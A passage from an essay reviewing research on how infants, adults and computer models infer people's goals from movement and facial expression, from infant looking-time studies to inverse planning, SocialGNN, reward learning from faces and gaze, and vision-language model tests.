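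Csibra explains this with what he and Gergely call the teleological stance. The infant expects a movement to be an efficient way to reach its end state in the physical surroundings. Given any two of the movement, the surroundings and the end state, the infant may be able to work out the third. In another animation, a large ball followed a small one but never caught it on screen. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if the small ball stopped and the large one went past it, as if they had expected a capture they had never seen.

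In the report's terms, the teleological stance is an assumption about the planner, but Csibra stresses that it needn't involve attributing desires or beliefs to anyone. An infant who uses it identifies only the immediate outcome of a movement.

Younger infants also expect agents to act efficiently. Liu and Spelke (2017) found that six-month-olds expect agents to use little effort, and Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested three-month-olds. Infants watched a person reach over a barrier and touch a ball, which lit up. After the barrier was removed, they looked for 15.4 seconds when she still took the roundabout path and 12.4 seconds when she reached straight for the ball. Other infants at first saw the same hand movements, but with the barrier edited in behind the ball. They looked slightly longer at the direct reach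 (10.1 seconds against 8.8). When the ball lit up half a second late and without being touched, infants who had seen the barrier in the way showed no preference.

So identical movements led to different expectations at the test, depending on the surroundings and on whether the hand seemed to cause something. But observers can use the surroundings only if they already expect people to avoid needless effort.

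By ten months, infants can use effort to judge how much someone wants a thing. The Harvard Gazette (2017) describes a study in which they inferred the value of a goal from how hard an agent would work for it. In one version, the agent jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused a medium one, and jumped a medium barrier to reach another target but refused a high one. If V₁ and V₂ are the values of the targets, and the agent jumps only when the value exceeds the cost, then

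cost of low < V₁ < cost of medium < V₂ < cost of high

The infants expected the agent to choose the second target when it could have either. This expectation is the closest thing in infancy to inferring a reward function. But if the agent jumped only when a target was worth less than the effort, the same jumps would mean that it valued the first target more.

Even when someone plans sensibly, an observer needs to see what they choose as the effort required varies to work out what they prefer. Liu (2021) gives the example of someone who ignores a banana on the far side of the room. The person may like bananas, but not enough to fetch one, or may like apples and bananas equally and have chosen an apple because it was easier to get.

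### What practice adds

Another possibility is that infants learn what reaching is for by doing it. Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham tested this in 2005 by giving three-month-olds mittens covered in Velcro, which let them pick up soft toys by batting at them. After a few minutes of practice, infants in Woodward's experiment looked longer when the person reached for a new toy, as six-month-olds do, while infants without the training didn't. This is strong evidence that an infant's own actions can change how she sees someone else's.

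It is less clear what the mittens taught them. Liu and colleagues point out that the effect was oddly narrow, since trained infants saw a goal only when the other person wore the same mittens and touched the same toys. But it also extended beyond what infants had practised. Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, found that mitten training led infants to expect efficient reaches around barriers, although they had practised without barriers. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants already understood that people cause changes by touching things, and that the mittens made grasping, which had been puzzling, a clear case of this.

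Their own results support that suggestion, because untrained three-month-olds expected efficient reaches once a touch had an obvious effect. Motor resonance can't easily explain this, since the infants had no reaching programme of their own to match. It also can't easily explain why infants of six to eight months were more surprised by an inefficient path than by a movement no human arm could make, a finding discussed in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*.

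Experience matters for more specific goals. Applin and Kibbe (2019) describe a study in which six-month-olds looked ahead to the mouth when they saw someone lift a spoon, but didn't look ahead to the hair when someone lifted a comb. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals* (Woo, 2023) reviews evidence that infants begin to see opening a box as a way of getting the toy inside at about the age when they can do such two-step actions themselves. Practice may cause this understanding, but the understanding and the skill could also both depend on a growing ability to keep two steps in mind.

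The evidence therefore favours the view that observers' assumptions are partly learned and partly inherited. Infants learn that spoons go to mouths, and probably that reaches are directed at objects. But they expect agents to pursue goals efficiently from so early an age, and apply this expectation so readily to animated balls, that Armstrong's evolved modules are a reasonable explanation. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* adds that other species probably share the ability to interpret actions as goal-directed, which also fits an inherited origin.

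But three-month-olds have spent three months watching adults move efficiently, so they may have learned to expect it. The experiments show only that infants don't need to reach to have this expectation. Even if they do learn it from watching, watching can teach them that people take short paths to wherever they end up, but not that people want to end up there.

### Observers who differ from the people they watch

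If a movement or expression were enough to determine a person's goal, anyone who could see it clearly should be able to identify the goal. Accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the observer resembled the person or had met similar people before. Comparisons between groups test this prediction.

Armstrong illustrates variation between cultures with Joan Miller's 1984 study of how people in India and the United States explain behaviour. American adults referred more to a person's character, and Hindu adults referred more to circumstances. In one story, a lawyer's passenger fell off the lawyer's motorcycle and hit his head. The lawyer left him at a hospital and went on to court, and the passenger later died. Americans tended to see the lawyer as irresponsible, while Indians tended to mention his duty to be in court. The first explanation implies that he cared too little about the passenger, whereas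 the second leaves open that he may have cared a good deal but had little choice because of his role.

The difference between the countries was small among eight-year-olds and grew with age, which suggests that it comes from learning. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found a similar difference in 1994 using cartoons of fish. American students were more inclined than Chinese students to explain one fish's movement by something inside it, and Chinese students gave more weight to the other fish. The two groups didn't differ in this way when explaining the movements of inanimate objects, so the difference probably doesn't come from a general habit of thought about causes.

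These studies show that people who see the same behaviour can differ in how much of it they attribute to wants and how much to circumstances. They don't show who is right, since nobody knows what the lawyer wanted and the fish wanted nothing. They also rely on what people say, and people may leave out an explanation that seems too obvious or rude to mention.

Studies of autistic people can measure observers' accuracy, because researchers know what happened to the people on film or what they meant to convey. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues (2016) asked non-autistic observers to guess an event from someone's reaction to it, a method called retrodiction. The observers identified the event more often when the person reacting was not autistic. Yet a second group of observers rated the autistic people as equally expressive for three of the four events. The autistic people's faces apparently showed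 something that the first group didn't know how to interpret.

Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic people to act out interactions by moving two triangles, much as in Heider and Simmel's film. Non-autistic observers were better at recognising what an animation was meant to portray when a non-autistic person had made it, but autistic observers had no such advantage with animations by other autistic people. Montobbio and colleagues, mentioned earlier, however, found that each group tended to use the features that were informative in its own group's reaches.

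An autistic observer moves more like other autistic people but has usually spent most of his life among people who aren't autistic, so his own movements and his experience may lead him to different assumptions. Both lead a non-autistic observer to the same assumptions. The results are hard to explain as misreading caused only by a deficit in autistic people, since non-autistic observers also do worse with people unlike themselves.

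A chimpanzee's wide, toothy grin is frequently a sign of fear, but many people take it for happiness, and greeting cards and films have often used it that way. Subordinate rhesus macaques typically bare their teeth silently at dominant ones as a sign of submission. In some more tolerant species, including Tonkean macaques, animals use a similar display in friendly encounters.

Laëtitia Maréchal and colleagues (2017) showed people photographs of Barbary macaques with aggressive, distressed, friendly and neutral faces. People who had worked with the monkeys for at least two months judged the faces better than people with no experience. Seeing labelled examples first improved another inexperienced group's judgements of neutral and distressed faces, but this group still struggled to do better than chance at recognising aggressive, distressed and friendly faces.

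### Missing information and unfamiliar information

An ecological psychologist can accept all these results and reply, as with feints, that some observers haven't yet learned to pick up the right variable. On this view, the tourist who thinks a frightened monkey is smiling has attended to the teeth and missed whatever distinguishes fear from pleasure. The macaque experts' better scores show that experience can teach observers to detect information that was already there.

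But experience would also help if it gave observers a better prior. Someone who has spent two months with Barbary macaques may have found a feature of the face that only frightened animals show, or may have learned what bared teeth usually mean in this species. Both accounts predict that observers improve with training, so the improvement doesn't support one over the other.

A better test would mix two groups and conceal which group each person belongs to. Suppose that a high wrist is followed by drinking 80% of the time in one group and by pouring 80% of the time in the other. An observer who sees equal numbers from both groups, without knowing who belongs to which, can do no better than 50% from the wrist. An observer who is told the group can reach 80%. Now suppose that a wide grip is followed by pouring 80% of the time in both groups, and that the fingers differ when people drink. Then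 an observer who learns to look at the fingers can reach 80% without being told the group.

Researchers could first look for such a shared feature with a classifier trained on both groups together, then train observers with feedback and test them on new people. If observers learned to read intentions well in both groups without knowing which group each person belonged to, the ecological reply would be right about those intentions, at least within the two populations. If observers and the classifier both succeeded only when given the person's group, the same movement would fit different intentions depending on who made it, and observers would be relying on a constraint about that kind of person.

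The same test could compare species. Experts on rhesus macaques could judge the bared-teeth displays of Tonkean macaques from close-up pictures that hid the animal's species. If they saw submission in friendly faces, their skill would depend on a fact about rhesus macaques. An ecological psychologist could reply that in normal life the species is also visible, and the whole animal specifies what its face alone does not. That may be true, but it depends on which species exist and how each behaves, just as the accuracy of the fish's judgement of distance depends on what is in its river.

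Understanding between humans and aliens would be harder still. Armstrong's *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* uses an alien visitor to show how a mistaken assumption can lead an observer to dismiss evidence against it. Her species is sincere in public and under strong emotion, and she assumes that humans are the same. She hears people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, sees them behave obediently, and concludes that the praise is sincere. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she discounts the explanation because she thinks humans are insincere when they speak calmly in private.

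One commenter suggests that she find a fact people have a motive to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements are more accurate. That is a good test of honesty about facts she can check herself. It would also give her some reason to trust calm private speech about values, but only if people are honest about what they want in the same settings where they are honest about everything else.

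Feedback has a similar limit for human observers. A keeper who misreads a macaque may get bitten, and will learn to expect an animal with bared teeth to back away from a dominant one. If it backs away from a piece of fruit, it may want the fruit badly but be too frightened to take it, or it may not be hungry. The keeper could find out by removing the dominant animal and seeing whether the other comes back, but only if he assumes that an animal that is no longer afraid will take what it wants.

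## Computer models that read goals from movement and expression

A keeper can assume, without noticing, that a macaque takes what it wants once it is no longer afraid. Someone who programs a computer to read goals has to write that assumption into the program or supply training examples that contain it. We can then change the assumption, keep the movement the same, and see whether the program infers a different goal.

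### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. They propose that observers choose between such explanations by inverse planning, which means running a model of a roughly rational agent backwards. By Bayes' rule,

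P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is the observer's prior over goals. The term before it comes from a planner and carries the premise of near-rational action. Like the earlier planners, this one is noisily rational, and the agent incurs a penalty for each step until it reaches its goal. The agent takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(β Q(a)), where Q(a) is minus the expected total penalty if it starts with a. Here β is how reliably the agent takes lower-penalty routes, not a discount factor as before.

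Suppose a shape on a screen is equally likely to be heading for A or B, and a wall with a gap in it blocks the direct path. If the goal is A, the route round the wall is one step shorter than the route through the gap. If the goal is B, the route through the gap is two steps shorter. The shape goes round the wall. The table simplifies the model to a single choice between the two routes.

| β | What the observer assumes about the shape | Chance of going round if the goal is A | Chance of going round if the goal is B | Probability that the goal is A |
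|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | usually takes the shorter route | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | often wanders | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 0 | ignores its goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | usually takes the longer route | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The path is the same in every row, but the inferred goal changes with β and the prior. Inverse planning therefore moves the underdetermination problem from the goal to the choice of β and the prior.

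Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Sixteen people watched dots move through mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was at various points along the path. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with a model in which the goal could change along the way, at 0.93 with a model that allowed one stop on the way, and at 0.82 with a model that had one fixed goal.

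A much simpler rule, that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The rule failed mainly when the latest step fitted two goals and the earlier route favoured one of them. For example, when a dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it, people rated A almost twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them nearly equal ratings. This is good evidence that people use the whole path and expect it to be efficient, although the rule would work almost as well for them most of the time.

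The models also differ in how they explain a change of direction. The fixed-goal model fitted best with β at 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as carelessness. The changing-goal model fitted best with β at 2, because it could explain the same detour as a new goal. People's ratings favoured the second explanation, but the ratings reflect how viewers interpreted the movement. The dots had no goals of their own, and the instructions described them as intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal.

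In a second experiment, people saw the whole path first and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The best value of β for the changing-goal model fell from 2 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the new instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go, though looking back may also have been harder. If the instructions were responsible, one sentence about the aliens changed people's assumptions about how the aliens plan.

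### Helping and hindering

The same method can cover goals that concern someone else's goals. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, made animations in which a large agent and a small one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted one of the two objects. The large agent might want an object too, or it might want to affect the small one, in which case its reward was

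R(large) = ρ × expected R(small) − cost of its own action

The large agent is helping if ρ is positive and hindering if ρ is negative. This definition has the advantage of not specifying a particular movement, since the large agent could help by pushing the small one towards the flower, shifting a boulder or getting out of the way.

Twenty adults judged the large agent's goal at four points in each of 24 animations. Ullman and colleagues compared the adults' judgements with the inverse planning model and with a statistical model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how that distance was changing. They fitted the cue model to the adults' judgements.

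| Judgements | Correlation with inverse planning | Correlation with visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cues were enough to recognise an agent heading for a tree, but they were poor at distinguishing helping from hindering. They also transferred badly between types of scene. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue model to scenes without a movable boulder and tested it on scenes with one, the correlation fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, it fell to 0.36.

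The planning model also made mistakes. In one animation, the large agent went out of its way to push the small one a single step towards the flower. People took this as strong evidence of helping, apparently because they count help even when it is pointless. Under the model, it wasn't strong evidence, because the small agent was already near the flower and a sensible helper wouldn't have made the effort.

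The designers set β to 2. This rules out the reversed reading, in which the same pushes come from an agent that wants to hinder, likes exerting itself and keeps acting against its own goals. The model's match with human judgements is good evidence that people also dismiss this reading, but nothing in the animations justifies dismissing it.

### Networks that skip the planner

Another kind of model makes social judgements directly from what is visible, which is close to Gallagher and Varga's idea that experience tunes perception itself. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, built a network called SocialGNN. For each frame of a video, it receives the position, velocity, angle and size of every shape, the positions of walls and landmarks, and a link between any two touching shapes. It combines the frames and classifies the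 interaction as friendly, neutral or adversarial, without representing any goals.

One study used PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film, to compare SocialGNN with SIMPLE, an inverse planning program that also simulates the physics of each scene. SocialGNN predicted people's most common rating better than SIMPLE did on 400 standard videos. SIMPLE did better on 100 videos with new layouts and new goals, though it needed thousands of times as much computing power. A similar network without the links between shapes did worse than SocialGNN on both sets.

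Malik and Isik trained SocialGNN on videos labelled with the most common human rating, and tested it against the same kind of rating. If every rater had swapped the words "friendly" and "adversarial", the network would have learned the swapped labels just as accurately. The human labels therefore supply the premise that modellers build into the planner in inverse planning. The network's accuracy is not evidence that movement alone was enough to determine the answers. Those answers may still be right, and the network may be a fair model of how someone who grew up among people learns to see a quarrel.

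The labels also differ from the goals that the animators' program gave the shapes. Of 296 videos made with neutral goals, the most common rating was friendly for 80 and adversarial for 120. Two shapes that were each programmed to take a ball to the same corner could look as if they were cooperating. If we count the programmed goals as the truth, a network trained on the ratings learns people's mistakes as well as their correct judgments.

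In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained an extended SocialGNN on the programmed goals. They compared it with SIMPLE, Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and an inverse planner that ignored physics. Two hundred people judged 100 test videos, choosing among 36 possible goals for each shape. They correctly identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, and none of the other models reached 0.6.

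In videos where two shapes wanted the same object in different places, SocialGNN got the relationship wrong every time, often because two shapes pulling on a ball move much like two shapes carrying it together. SIMPLE simulated both possibilities and found that the jerky motion didn't fit a shared destination. It still identified only 59% of the goals in these videos, compared with 76% for people, because it often mistook a shape that wanted the ball for one that only wanted to stop its opponent.

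Unlike the earlier models, SIMPLE infers each shape's strength along with its goal. A shape that leaves a ball alone may not have the goal of moving it, or may be too weak, and the program compares these explanations. It therefore learns part of the planner from behaviour, but not whether the shapes are trying to achieve their goals at all. SIMPLE also started with something close to the right planner, an advantage no observer of people has, because the videos were made with a physics simulator and a planner of the same general design as its own.

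Human observers don't seem to need that match. Ying and colleagues had three people steer the shapes by keyboard towards assigned goals, and observers' most common answer was right for 96.5% of the goals. But these players were also doing their best to reach them.

People may use both kinds of process. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned 25 people as they watched PHASE videos. Each model explained some activity that the other didn't, both in an area linked to seeing social interactions and in one linked to reasoning about minds. The researchers had expected SocialGNN to match the first area and SIMPLE the second. In an exploratory analysis, brain activity resembled SocialGNN most in the early to middle part of a video, while its resemblance to SIMPLE built up more slowly. Both models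 still needed a premise that the videos didn't supply.

### Learning rewards from eyes and faces

The models so far describe observers, but engineers have also built systems that try to learn what someone wants from their signals, so that a machine can act on it. Three systems from 2019 and 2020 are no longer current, but they show clearly how designers gave a signal its meaning. They appear in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019), *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), and *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

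| | Task | Signal | What fixed its meaning | Test on new people or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saran and colleagues | placing a ladle on a table | how long the person looked at each object | a rule the designers wrote | 100 simulated layouts of the same objects |
| Li and colleagues | training a character in a Mario game | facial expression | the key the person pressed at the time | new people, same game |
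| Cui and colleagues | watching a simulated taxi | facial expression and head movement | payment tied to the taxi's score | ten new people; then a robot sorting rubbish |

The first system dealt with a clear case of underdetermination. Saran and colleagues asked people to put a ladle either to the left of a red plate or to the right of a yellow bowl. The plate and bowl were side by side, so both instructions led to the same spot. The robot had to work out which object mattered, because in a new layout the two goals would lead to different places.

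The model used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a prior over reward functions and assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational. Without information about gaze, its choice between the two readings was close to arbitrary. After five video demonstrations, the model did well if the true instruction concerned the plate and badly if it concerned the bowl. After a single demonstration in which the person moved the robot's arm by hand, it did well for the bowl and badly for the plate.

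People looked longer at the object in their instruction, so the designers penalised any reward function that ranked the objects differently from looking time. If someone looked at the bowl for three seconds and the plate for one, a reward function that gave the plate more weight received a penalty of 3. With five video demonstrations, the penalty cut the loss from acting on the wrong reward by an average of 67.4%. Most of the gain was on the bowl, where the loss fell from 0.678 to 0.046.

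Given the rule, gaze can separate goals that lead to the same movement. But the rule holds only where people look at things because they matter to the task in the way the designers expect. When people moved the robot's arm by hand, they kept glancing at its gripper, which shows where the work was difficult rather than what they wanted. The man at the kitchen table may look at the beer for a long time because he wants it or because he is trying to resist it, and a rule that inferred reward from looking would get the second case wrong.

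Li and colleagues used people's own key presses to label videos of their faces. Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, trained a game character by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval while a camera recorded them. The data were usable for 498 visitors. The researchers trained a network to predict from two seconds of video which key a person had pressed, and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

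The network was right 66% of the time for people who had received no special instructions, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70% for people told that their expressions would help to train the character, 73% for people competing against friends or family, and 78% for people in both situations. The network thus did best when people exaggerated their expressions and worst with the spontaneous ones that an observer would see in everyday life.

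The researchers then replayed the recorded games, replacing the key presses with predicted approval. In the first three groups, the character learned little more than it would have from random feedback. In the last group, it scored about 10, compared with about 20 if every prediction had been correct.

Even those scores rest on a questionable assumption about what the trainers wanted. Performance dropped partway through training, and Li and colleagues observed that by then many people were teaching the character more complex tricks, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. The score fell because the trainers no longer cared only about points, but an observer who judged success by points would have called this bad teaching.

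EMPATHIC comes closest to reading people who aren't trying to communicate. Seventeen people watched a taxi drive around a grid and weren't told to teach it anything. The taxi gained 6 points for collecting a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay rose and fell with its score. Because the researchers knew the points, they could label each moment of the video of participants' faces with its reward, then train a network to infer the reward from the face.

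They first tried the task themselves. Six of them watched the recordings with the events disguised and ranked the three kinds of event from people's reactions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average score from guessing, they averaged 0.21. The best scored 0.57, and one did worse than guessing. The faces evidently carried some information about the points, but it was hard to use.

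The trained network ranked the events better than chance in recordings it hadn't seen of the same people. It then learned live from ten new people, updating its estimate of the points as they reacted. The taxi did better than one driving at random in nine of the ten sessions, and the most probable estimate led to the best way of driving in seven. Cui and colleagues also applied the network to a robot meant to put cans in a recycling bin. A ranking of eight of the robot's performances, based on the average reactions of 14 of the original watchers, scored 0.70.

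This transfer is impressive, partly because the network receives only the face as input, so nothing in it is specific to taxis. But this also means it can't use the situation to tell a pleased smile from an amused or frustrated one, and the researchers note that smiles can mean any of these. The robot test used the same people as before, and their pay again depended on the machine's earnings.

We can use payment to determine what a facial expression means only if people want the money. That is a safe assumption in a short experiment, and it makes EMPATHIC's predictions useful for people who care about how a machine performs. We could extend the method to the drinker by paying volunteers not to touch a beer and recording their faces when they give in. But a network trained on those recordings would learn how people look when they lose a bonus, and we would still have to assume that they look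 the same when they break a promise to themselves.

A later system uses brain activity instead of faces. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned to move objects round obstacles, using people's decoded brain responses as its reward. It did significantly better than an arm rewarded only sparsely, and about as well as one whose designers had written a detailed reward by hand. This could save designers a lot of work. However, they could measure the arm's success because they had already decided what it should do.

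### Models that read text and video

Vision-language models, which process images or video as well as text, learn from huge collections of human-produced material that include many judgements about what other people want. They don't need hand-written rules about gaze or judgements collected from paid observers. If these models read intentions well, they have probably learned our assumptions about people's goals along with our descriptions of them.

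Early results were poor. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, on judging social mistakes in conversations between people and robots. The best had an accuracy of 0.32. Those models are now out of date, but tests from 2026 still show a weakness with visual evidence. In *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026), models had to achieve goals with another participant in simulated social situations. Their average score was 77.42 when talk and reasoning were mostly enough, and 56.53 when success depended on cues such as expression, posture or gaze. Every model did worse on the second kind of task. Some of the gap may exist because those tasks were harder in other ways, since the researchers sorted existing tasks instead of comparing the same tasks with and without visual cues.

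*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) changed the visual input while keeping the task the same. It tested 16 models in cooperative and competitive games where players had to signal to each other without words. Most of the open-source models failed to produce signals that pointed consistently in the right direction, and players often failed to act on the signals available to them. For one small model, changing the visual input made almost no difference, which suggests that it relied on expectations about what people do that it had learned from language. Another model produced better signals with no visual input at all.

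The same test included a system with an explicit, structured model of other players' minds, and that system succeeded at both producing and using signals. The task was therefore possible, and the other models failed because of how they worked. Their failures don't show that a general-purpose model couldn't learn the task.

A model could also score higher on such tests without reading goals. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) adapted Woodward's two-toy experiment for adults and for eight vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Viewers watched a video and chose which of two pictures would come next. Of 100 adults, 75 chose correctly when the mover was animate, and 81 of another 100 did when it was inanimate. In Woodward's original experiments, infants showed no clear expectation about inanimate movers,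 which is why researchers took their response to a reaching person as a sign that they saw a goal. Most of the adults expected the mover to return to the same object in either case, so a model that picks the right picture may have learned only that movers tend to do this.
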